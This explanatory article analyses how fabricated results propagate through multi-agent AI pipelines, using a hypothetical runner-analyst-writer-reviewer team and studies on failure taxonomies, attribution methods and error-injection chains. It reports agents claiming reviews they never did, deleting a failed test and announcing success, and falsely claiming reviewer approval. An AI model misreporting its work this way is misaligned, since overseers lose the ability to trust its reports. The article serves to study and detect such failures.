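# How fabricated results spread through multi-agent and multi-step AI systems

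## How an invented result becomes another agent's input

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task and exchange messages or files. Each agent does part of the work and builds on what the others report, usually without seeing how they arrived at it. If one agent reports a test score without having run the test, the next agent may use that score in a calculation and pass on the answer. The score is a fabricated result, meaning a finding, measurement, source or completed action that an agent reports without any basis, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. When one agent's error causes errors in the agents that rely on it, the chain is called an error cascade.

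### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer lets it work on a task in steps, under its own instructions and usually with tools. According to *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent receives a task, makes a plan, acts, observes the result and adjusts. It repeats this cycle until it completes the task or reaches a stopping point, such as a pause for human review.

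An agent acts by making tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as a web search or a command to run a program, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the output to the text the model reads next. When an agent runs a test this way, the test program produces the score and the model only copies it. But the model can also write a score when no program has run, and someone who reads only that sentence can't tell the difference.

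A model can take into account only what fits in its context window at one time, including its instructions and the latest tool output. Anthropic lists weaker reasoning among the effects of overfilling the window. The trace is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool output, so people can use it to check whether an agent really ran a test. Researchers also use traces to annotate failed runs, but the other agents on the team usually never see them.

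### Why developers split the work

The limits of the context window are one reason to use several agents. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs large teams in which planner agents divide up a goal and worker agents carry out the pieces. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suggests that a single agent drifts on a long job because it has to hold the overall goal, its current position and the details of the work at once. A planner that never writes code keeps its context free of detail, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow piece. Lin suspects this separation matters more than the time saved by working in parallel.

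Using several agents can still save a lot of time. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives figures for Claude Research, a tool in which a lead agent sends out several others. Running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, and the team beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains from such teams to the extra text. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had wondered why anyone would run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt usually does the job, but he changed his mind after reading Anthropic's description of how it built Claude Research (Willison, 2025). Anthropic still advises customers to start with a single agent.

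According to Epoch AI, the large gains come on tasks that split into parts needing little shared context. If the lead agent doesn't need to see how a helper did its part, it can build on a fabricated result without detecting that the helper never did the work.

Teams of agents have become very large. In July 2026 Lin described a system for hundreds of concurrent agents that peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per second; a version from earlier in the year had peaked at roughly 1,000 per hour. On one task, rebuilding the SQLite database program from only its documentation, the new system passed 80% of a held-out test suite in four hours. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the programmer Jarred Sumner, also in 2026, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel,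 with two reviewers on each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines in eleven days. No person reads work at that speed, so in most cases only another agent or a program could notice a result that an agent made up.

### Three arrangements and what crosses each hand-off

A hand-off is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Upstream agents work earlier in the process, and downstream agents work later. A team's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. Anthropic advises users choosing among its own products to decide largely by who coordinates the work and whether the workers need to talk to each other. Three topologies are common, and large systems often mix them.

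In a **fixed chain**, the developer sets the order of the agents in advance. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a company that automates its data analysis. A scoping agent decides what kind of analysis a request needs, a data agent extracts and cleans the data, and an analysis agent runs the statistics. The results then go to an automatic check or a senior data scientist. Each agent receives the output of the previous stage. Unless the developer arranges for more, the analysis agent receives only the dataset, which is supposed to be clean.

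In some systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among subagents, which each do one part and report back. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the orchestrator passes a subagent only a text prompt, so a file path or an earlier decision reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator includes it there. The exception is a variant called a fork, which starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. Only the subagent's final message returns to the orchestrator, while its tool calls and their outputs stay in a separate transcript file. The orchestrator may then summarise that message in its own answer. Subagents can have subagents of their own, so a result may lose detail several times before it reaches the top-level orchestrator.

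The software does check what the subagent returns. It marks the output as partial if the subagent reached its turn limit, and it never presents an error from the model's server as a result. It also scans the final message for text that imitates system tags or conversation markers, which might otherwise be mistaken for instructions. It neutralises some of these imitations and flags others, but never removes or rewords the subagent's text. These checks are useful, but they don't detect when a subagent ends its turn normally and reports a score it never measured.

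The orchestrator calls a subagent the same way it calls any other tool, and the subagent's report comes back as a tool result. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently as long as they can treat each other this way, with well-defined inputs and outputs. But a subagent's report about a test arrives through the same channel as a test program's output, even though the report is prose written by a model and the output comes from the test itself.

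In systems of **peers with a shared forum or memory**, agents post to a common discussion or read from and write to a central store, so no agent needs to relay information between the others. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a version the company sells, in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a message board, and a verifier checks their work. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. With the stronger of two models, the team of agents found 266 flaws.

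Agents in such a team pass on work through posts, notes or files that aren't addressed to any particular agent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with 1,000 agents, which logged finished work in a shared database. An agent that writes such an entry may not know who will rely on it, or when. How much this matters depends on the task. Anthropic points out that when agents searched for security flaws, one agent's miss did not directly undermine another's work, because each was looking for separate flaws. The parts of a large program depend on each other, so a mistake in one can undermine work on the others.

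### The runner, the analyst, the writer and the reviewer

The running example is a hypothetical team of four agents asked to find out whether a new method for answering questions beats the old one. The old method averaged 78.1% over two earlier runs on a 500-item test.

The first agent, the runner, is supposed to test the new method. It never runs the test, but it reports, "The new method reaches 84.2% accuracy on the 500 items." The analyst subtracts the 78.1% baseline from this figure and reports a gain of 6.1 points. The writer turns the gain into a paragraph for the final document and calls the new method "clearly better". The reviewer repeats the subtraction, gets 6.1 and approves the paragraph.

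The arithmetic is correct at every step, and the figure passes a crude plausibility check because 84.2% of 500 is exactly 421, a whole number of right answers. But the runner never ran the test. The only evidence of this is in the runner's trace, which contains no call to the test program and isn't shared with the other agents in this team.

The four agents form a chain, but the runner's sentence would reach the analyst in the other arrangements too. An orchestrator would receive it as the runner's final message and copy it into the analyst's prompt. On a forum, the runner would post it, and the analyst, or several analysts, would read it there.

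### Four ways to get the same wrong sentence

The definition of a fabricated result leaves out intent because a trace can show what an agent did but rarely what it intended. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato et al., 2026) similarly defines overclaiming as when an agent's final response reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition also ignores whether the delivered work is correct. By the same logic, the runner's report would still have been a fabrication even if someone later ran the test and the new method scored exactly 84.2%.

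Other errors can produce the same sentence. Suppose the runner did run the test, but the scoring program counted blank answers as correct. The 84.2% is then an honest mistake, and the trace contains a real run with a wrong output. Or the runner may have found the number in last month's log, and someone has changed the method since. The figure is then a stale fact, which was true of the old method. Finally, an outsider may have edited the results file that the runner reads, which makes the figure a planted lie. In fault injection, researchers similarly put an error into a system to see how far it spreads.

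Each case needs a different fix. Rechecking the scoring program would expose the mistake, a date would expose the stale figure, and better control over who can write to the file would keep out the lie. Asking for the program's output would be enough to expose the fabrication, because no output exists. But the analyst usually cannot tell which fix it needs, because it reads the same "84.2% accuracy on 500 items" in all four cases.

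Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about how downstream agents treat fabricated figures by planting false ones, provided these are as plausible as the figures agents invent. Such an experiment does not measure how often agents invent figures.

### How often agents report work they did not do

Estimates of how often agents misreport their work vary a great deal with what studies count. Tosato and colleagues asked twelve agents, eight built on proprietary models and four on openly available ones, to review collections of files, and compared each final report with the trace. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file it was supposed to read. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This amounts to about 55% of all runs, but the rate of fabrication in the strict sense is lower, since that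 figure includes reports that only omitted the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Requiring the agents to delegate to subagents led them to cover more files, but a large majority of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

Misrepresentation looks less common in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI behaviour research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced with a green check mark that the tests were converted. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work, so a reported approval can itself be fabricated.

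The 2% figure counts only severe cases across all kinds of work, while the file reviews were long, tedious and easy to cut short. A given team's rate probably depends on which of these its work resembles. Even at the lower rate, if each of fifty agents misreported its work 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 64% of runs would contain at least one such report. This is only a rough estimate, because a coding session differs from a subagent's assignment and agents built on the same model are hardly independent.

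In the invented team, the runner has already sent out its sentence, and what happens next depends on three things. The first is whether the error survives as agents restate it, with 84.2% becoming 6.1 points and then "clearly better". The second is whether the other agents believe it or one of them asks to see the test output first. The third is whether checking removes it, since the reviewer in this team did check and found nothing wrong with the subtraction.

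## What recorded failures of agent teams show

The runner's 84.2% is hypothetical, but researchers have collected thousands of real runs in which teams of agents failed. In a few of these, one agent invented a result and another accepted it. Some studies sort the failures into types and count them, while others trace a failed run back to the agent and step where the error entered.

### How MAST sorts failures

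*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, wrote down whatever went wrong and grouped similar problems, rather than starting with a list of failure types. They stopped when further traces showed nothing new. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.

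Three annotators then tried out the definitions. In each of three rounds they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high, but that figure comes from a handful of traces, labeled by people who had just spent about ten hours settling what the definitions meant. Traces from two systems not used to build the taxonomy are a better test, and on those the kappa was 0.79.

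OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces from seven systems. On traces that the experts had also labelled, the model agreed with them on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement. Most failure types are absent from most traces, so two annotators who usually answer "no" would agree about 74% of the time by chance. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

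MAST has 14 failure types in three groups. Flaws in system design make up about 44% of the labelled failures, poor coordination between agents 32%, and poor verification 24%. The most common type, at 15.7%, is needlessly repeating a completed step. Four other types most closely resemble how a fabricated result spreads.

| Failure type | What happens | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one thing and does another | 13.2% |
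| Incorrect verification | An agent checks a result and gets the check wrong | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip the check or do only part of it | 8.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on a wrong assumption | 6.8% |

The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not the percentage of runs in which each type occurred.

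They also don't measure how often fabrications spread. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from limits of the base model, including hallucination (when a model produces false content), but they exclude these to focus on failures that better design could reduce, so MAST has no type for an invented result. The four types in the table also cover many cases where no agent invented anything. In one example of a mismatch, an agent worked out how to fix a bug but sent the planner the relevant code without the fix. In an example of a wrong assumption, a team that needed an access token for a music service used the account password instead.

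### Invented results under other labels

The four shares add up to 37.3%, but this is not an upper limit on the share of invented results, because Cemri and colleagues classified some of them under other types. Two of their published examples come from HyperAgent, a system in which a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code.

In the first run, the team was fixing a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The agent responsible for running tests wrote some test output and said it was "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and treated the tests as passed. The taxonomy lists the run as a case of disobeying a role and withholding information, because another agent had thought of a possible fix and did not share it.

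The first agent correctly described its output as an example, but the planner read it as a real run. So a team can end up with a fabricated result even when the upstream agent labels its work honestly, if the downstream agent drops the label.

In the second example, an editing agent reported that it had changed a method in Flask, a tool for building websites, but it had not. Another agent then ran a test script, which failed because the method didn't recognise the new parameter, and concluded that the edit was missing. Cemri and colleagues classified this run as premature termination. The script's output contradicted the false report, whereas in the matplotlib case no program had run, so the planner had only the other agent's text to rely on.

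These examples show that the problem occurs in real systems, but there are too few of them to estimate how often. To count the cases, someone would have to go back through the traces and label each occurrence.

### Checks that looked at the wrong thing

Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents did very little, even when instructed to check thoroughly. Often they checked only whether the code compiled or still contained comments marking unfinished work. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents as executives, programmers, reviewers and testers. It produced a chess program that compiled and passed its review phases but failed when run, because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. The reviewer in the running example makes a similar mistake when it checks the subtraction but not the test.

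A more elaborate check can fail too. In another run, agents had to work out how long a painter needed to finish 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five already done. One agent answered 14 hours. It then reviewed another agent's correct answer of 49, rated its confidence 10 out of 10, reported a calculation error that did not exist and kept its own answer.

Systems with dedicated checkers, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT (another simulated software company), generally had fewer failures in total, but bad checks were common even in their successful runs. The model annotator found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones; for MetaGPT the figures were about 17% and 28%. The samples were probably small, since the percentages fit about 30 runs per system. A careless check does no damage when the work is already right, so a team can finish many tasks correctly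 without anyone learning whether its reviewer would catch an invented score.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev without changing its model. On 32 programming tasks, the original system succeeded 25.0% of the time. When they rewrote the agents' instructions so that only a superior could end a conversation and the tester had to look for cases specific to the task, success rose to 34.4%. In a separate change, they turned the workflow into a loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds. This version succeeded 40.6% of the time.

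The reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6% are percentage points, and on 32 tasks they amount to three and five more working programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the same changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 points. The cause of the larger gain is also unclear. The main text attributes it to an added check of the program against the task's overall objective, while the appendix describes the loop, which adds rounds of revision. These may be the same change, in which case the extra rounds could have helped as much as the check.

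In a second experiment, on 200 mathematics problems, a team with a separate verifier did no better than the existing agents did when told to verify their solution. That instruction raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4, and from 84.25% to 89.00% with the later GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy to 88.83% with GPT-4o, but only to 85.50% with GPT-4, a gain that chance could explain.

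The MAST data covers only models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama. These are several generations older than the models in use at the end of 2026, so the shares probably no longer hold, particularly for simple faults such as repeating a step. However, Transluce still found false reports of finished work in its 2026 study of coding sessions.

### Two newer frameworks

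*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy that includes a label for invented evidence. The researchers studied debates, in which several agents answer a question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They classified 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. To test the labels, they asked three people to annotate each of 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors the annotators described fitted one of its detailed labels.

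In 567 of the failed debates (17.7%), the answer rested on weak, fabricated or otherwise unsupported evidence. In 764 (23.8%), agents guessed or asserted something without adequate evidence. A debate can fall into both categories, so the figures can't be added. The first category also includes debates where the evidence was weak but not invented. In 300 debates, agents ignored or failed to share a relevant tool result or piece of evidence they had.

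Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer. Errors in using tools and evidence were about as common in these debates (39%) as in comparable failed ones (38%). The large difference was in recovery. Groups failed to repair an error or keep the better answer when they had the opportunity in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones.

This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it. A debate that ends in a wrong answer after an agent has offered a better one counts as a recovery failure almost by definition. The labelling also differed, because the model that labelled successful debates did not know how they ended, while the instructions for labelling failed debates presupposed a failure. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps. The near-equal figures for evidence errors are a poor basis for concluding that fabricated evidence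 is harmless, especially because they cover all tool and evidence errors, not just fabrication.

Their controlled comparison is more convincing. They gave agent teams two sets of questions that require several linked facts, once with access to retrieved sources and once without. Access cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

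One error in a debate may also lead to another. After an agent made an unsupported assumption, the group went on to ignore a tool result in 11.4% of cases, about 1.5 times the rate at the same stage of debates without such an assumption. Pitre and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish cause. A hard question could produce both errors.

The debates used openly available models, some of them small, and every agent could read the others' explanations. Pitre and colleagues did not cover teams that develop software or communicate mainly through files. The debate figures may not apply to a chain, because an analyst who receives a single sentence from the runner has much less to question than a debater does.

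Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute examine failures in terms of governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they prepared for the Australian government. The framework has three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority. For each risk, Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to act.

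They analyse failures that arise between agents and treat the failures of a single agent as background. An invented score would be background, and another agent's acceptance of it would be the subject. The tiers determine who can inspect the evidence. A company that owns all four agents in the running example can open the runner's trace. If the runner belongs to a supplier, the company may see only what the shared rules require the supplier to disclose. If the runner is on the open internet, the company may not know whom to ask for the trace.

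### Finding where an error entered

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure, which even a good label for the failure doesn't show. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) formally defined the task and introduced a test set for it called Who&When.

An agent's mistake at a given step of a failed run is a decisive error if correcting it alone would have made the run succeed. In this test, everything before the step stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. When a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

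In the running example, suppose the new method is no better than the old one. If the runner had run the test, the analyst would have received the true score, so the runner's report is a decisive error. The reviewer's approval may be one too, since the reviewer could have asked for the test output and sent the work back. Under the earliest-error rule, the runner is the cause. That is a reasonable way to locate the origin, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure may find the reviewer easier to fix.

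The definition applies only to failed runs, so attribution can't reveal fabrications that turn out to be right. If the runner's invented score had happened to be right, the run would never have entered a data set of failures.

Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Most come from automatically assembled teams, in runs of at most ten steps. The rest come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, in runs of up to 130 steps. The tasks are practical questions that often require web searches.

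Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or 27 minutes per failure. If an agent had failed to find something online, they had to visit the same websites to check whether the information was there. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion. Nobody reran the teams with each step corrected, so the labels are expert judgments about what a correction would have done. Fault-injection studies avoid this uncertainty because the researchers know where they put the error.

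Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the decisive error. The model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log more likely to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent that made the error, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading step by step was best for finding the step where it occurred, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step about 11.6% of the time, which is more often than reading the whole log did. On the longest logs, all three methods came close to 0%.

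*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* explains that a method can name the correct agent but point to the wrong action, because one agent may act many times in a run. Someone who learns only which agent was at fault still has to search everything it did. The methods were more useful across many runs than within one. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors in Magentic-One.

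### Why the first visible failure is often not the origin

People usually notice a failure when they compare the final answer with the task, and by then several agents may have built on the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish the step that introduces an error, the steps that carry it forward, and the final symptom. In the running example, the analyst and the writer carry the error forward, because the only thing wrong with either step is its input. A reader of the log might well stop at the words "clearly better" because they sound overconfident, and miss the plainly stated figure that led to them.

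Logs also contain mistakes that had no effect on the outcome. An agent may make a formatting error that a later agent corrects, or miss a document that another agent finds. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attribution methods too often choose such errors as the cause of a failure because they are easy to see. They contrast missing information, which a later agent can still look up, with a fabrication that fills the gap. The fabrication is harder to check and tends to persist because nothing appears to be missing.

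Wang and colleagues' main example is a run from Who&When in which a team had to find the missing character in a program in the obscure programming language Unlambda. At step 8, the agent that browses the web returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on at step 9 without checking them. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution from the incomplete definitions, and the team answered "k" when the missing character was a backtick. Wang and colleagues say that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped, but not enough to make the run succeed, and that correcting step 12 would have helped most.

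The decisive error was therefore neither the earliest flaw nor the last step, where the wrong answer appeared. This is only one case, and that judgment depends on a model's estimate of what each correction would have achieved. A complete set of definitions at step 8 might have left the third agent nothing to invent. Still, the case contains two faults that a single label would not distinguish: a search result that was incomplete but not fabricated, and a fabrication that hid how incomplete it was.

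Examining a model's internal states doesn't make the origin of a failure much easier to find. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the numerical states that a language model forms for the steps of a run. These states only weakly separated the steps where failures began from other steps, so Jin and colleagues trained another model to bring out the difference.

### What the 2026 methods improved

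The newer methods gain accuracy mainly by tracing how information flows through a run. DCFA, the method of Wang and colleagues, first has a model list suspicious steps and connect them to others in a graph. It links an earlier step to a later one only if the model judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. After choosing a step that is likely at fault, DCFA examines the connected steps, simulates the final answer with successive steps corrected, and measures how much closer each correction brings it to the right answer.

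That last measurement requires the right answer, which Wang and colleagues supply. It suits a developer testing a system on known problems, but is less useful to someone who doubts a new result and has no correct value to compare it with.

EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, looks for the error that made a run fail without being given the correct answer. It starts at the final answer and traces back through the steps whose outputs fed into it. A model then goes through those steps in chronological order and marks where an error enters, where agents pass it on or change it, and where they correct it. EMFA also searches separately for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. It selects at most four candidates, and a model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

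| Method | Has the right answer? | Correct step, automatically assembled teams | Correct step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | No | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, average over six models | Yes | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |

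Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues had used for their main tests in 2025, so a newer model can't explain the gain. When they removed the part of their method that traces how errors spread, accuracy on the Magentic-One logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. The full method also identified the right agent in 66.7% of the shorter runs and 74.1% of the Magentic-One runs.

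Some of the differences between methods are small. EMFA leads CHIEF, the previous best method in its comparison, by 3.45 points on the Magentic-One logs, but there are only 58 of these logs, so the lead equals two logs. Researchers have also tuned one method after another on the same 184 failures, all from an older generation of agent teams, so accuracy on new systems could be lower.

Speed also matters if a developer wants to examine every failed run. DCFA takes about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 seconds for reading the log once. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps without having a language model write out any reasoning. It finds the right step more often than the language-model methods in Zhu's comparison and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them.

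Even the best of these methods misses the right step in half of the short runs and two-thirds of the Magentic-One runs. Fabricated results may be harder than average to trace, since Wang and colleagues say DCFA may fail to accurately attribute errors that come from a model's own hallucinations. The only evidence may be a missing action, as with the runner. Liao and colleagues supplement the model's judgment with simple rules that check whether an agent left out a required action. For the runner, such a check would only have to search its trace for a call to the test program.

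## How a fabricated result changes as it is passed along

Fault-injection experiments plant a false claim and follow it through the system, unlike failure attribution, which works backward from a failed run. The claim often changes along the way because agents calculate with it, reword it, drop it or sometimes correct it. A check that would have caught the original claim may miss the later version.

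### The survival formula

The simplest model imagines a chain of agents with a check at every hand-off. An error reaches the end only if it escapes all the checks, so its chance of surviving is a product:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

Here n is the number of agents, and sₖ is the chance that the check at hand-off k misses an error. If three checks each miss 30% of errors, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

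This is exact only if each sₖ is the miss rate for errors that escaped every earlier check. Developers usually know only the overall miss rate of each check, and multiplying those rates assumes that the checks fail independently. Two checks that work the same way might miss the same 30% of errors. The second would then catch nothing new, and survival would stay at 30% instead of falling to 9%.

The formula also assumes a single line of agents and that a caught error never returns. It treats an error as either present or absent, which doesn't fit the running example. By the time the writer has finished, the team has produced three unsupported claims (the 84.2%, the gain of 6.1 points and the words "clearly better"), and deleting the first leaves the other two in place.

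### The hallucination snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents much like the team in the running example. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer can't consult the filings.

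The study ran 140 financial questions through the chain and altered two or three numbers per question right after the researcher's step, for 346 errors in all. Dollar amounts and other large numbers were changed by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the right answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

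| Output of | GPT-4o found | Number matcher found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar describe an error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. They model this as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of moving to another state depends only on its current state.

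Detection fell most at the analyst's step, by 11.6 points for GPT-4o and 18.8 for the number matcher. Checking a growth rate requires the figures behind it, which may no longer be in the text. The reviewer made little difference, with GPT-4o's rate falling by another 2.3 points and the matcher's rising by 2.1. So most of the loss came from the analyst and the writer doing ordinary calculation and writing as instructed.

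At least one detector found 244 of the 346 errors at every stage, and a few errors became detectable again after both detectors had missed them, so Singh and Pawar overstate the loss of detectability when they call it nearly irreversible. The two detectors together found 97.7% of the errors at the first stage, although Singh and Pawar write that every error was detectable there. Their data support the weaker claim that no error escaped both detectors at all four stages.

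Some errors were hard to spot even before they changed. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to four more models, and the detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. These models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A large jump in a percentage often looks absurd, whereas a large company's costs could easily be 13% higher than they are. Newer models may do better, but reasoning alone cannot show that a plausible number is wrong if the source is missing. The runner's 84.2% is a percentage, but it is probably as hard to catch as the dollar amounts, since a gain of six points is ordinary for a new method. Alterations of less than 5% would presumably be even harder to catch, but the experiment did not include any.

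### Where 10.6% and 23.7% come from

Singh and Pawar report escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% for the three hand-offs, which multiply to a survival rate of about 10.6%. In a different experiment, they report that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected.

The 23.7% is the share of errors (82 of 346) that neither detector found in the final report. In that experiment, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and nothing checked their work at the hand-offs. The escape probabilities come from a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which a number-matching program acted as a gate at every hand-off. Each probability is the share of errors that the program missed at a given hand-off.

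| Figure | What it measures | Gates at hand-offs? |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | Survival predicted by multiplying the three miss rates | Yes |
| 16.2% | Altered values still in the final report | Yes |
| 23.7% | Errors that neither detector found in the final report | No |
| 60.7% | Altered values still in the final report | No |

The measured figure to compare with the 10.6% is therefore 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted a number, but the miss rates they multiplied already include those cases.

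A likelier reason is that the gates did not fail independently. The first gate caught 261 errors, and the second and third together caught only five that the first had missed. The other 80 of the 85 errors that escaped the first gate, or 94%, escaped all three. The formula predicts 43% because it multiplies miss rates measured over all 346 errors. Using 94% instead gives 23%, the share of all errors that no gate caught. This is close to 23.7% only by coincidence. Fewer altered values remained at the end than the gates missed, presumably because agents left some of the missed values out of their text.

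The three probabilities describe how well one program recognises altered numbers at three points, so they are a poor guide to what happens in a chain without gates. With no such program checking the numbers, 60.7% of the altered values reached the final report.

### Chains in which the error score fell

Another experiment from 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general-knowledge topics such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote a revised answer. The researchers split each answer into separate claims, estimated how likely each claim was to be false or unsupported, and combined the estimates into a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

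In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers call the last score divided by the first the amplification factor. A factor above 1 would mean that the chain had made the problem worse. The factor was about 0.64 for three-agent chains and 0.84 for two-agent chains.

Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents. An agent working alone scored 0.792. The answers from the longest chains in the main experiment therefore contained fewer doubtful claims but were slightly less accurate.

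The researchers also matched claims from one agent's answer to the next to track what happened to errors. The next agent corrected a claim in 35.2% of cases and weakened a false one in 19.4%. It kept a false claim unchanged in 21.3% of cases and made one worse in 7.3%. In 11.4% the claim disappeared, and in 3.8% the next agent distorted or removed a true claim. Corrections were more common at the second hand-off (38.6%) than at the first (31.8%), which is encouraging for chains whose agents all work on the same answer.

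The design also included chains with deliberately inserted errors, and longer chains of five and seven agents. These would have been the closest comparison to Singh and Pawar's experiment, but the published results give no separate figures for either. The recovery rates above are for errors the models made themselves.

The headline drop from 0.422 to 0.272 may also partly reflect a difference between models, with Llama 3 70B scoring better than GPT-5.3 on this measure wherever it is in the chain. GPT-5.3's average score in the main experiment equals the average for all first agents to six decimal places, and Llama's equals the average for all third agents. So GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama last, with DeepSeek-V3 between them.

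A smaller comparison of different orders helps separate the two effects. Chains finished at 0.263 and 0.271 when Llama went last, and at 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 went last. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it went first, so its answers improved when it could build on other agents' work, but by little more than half the size of the headline drop.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

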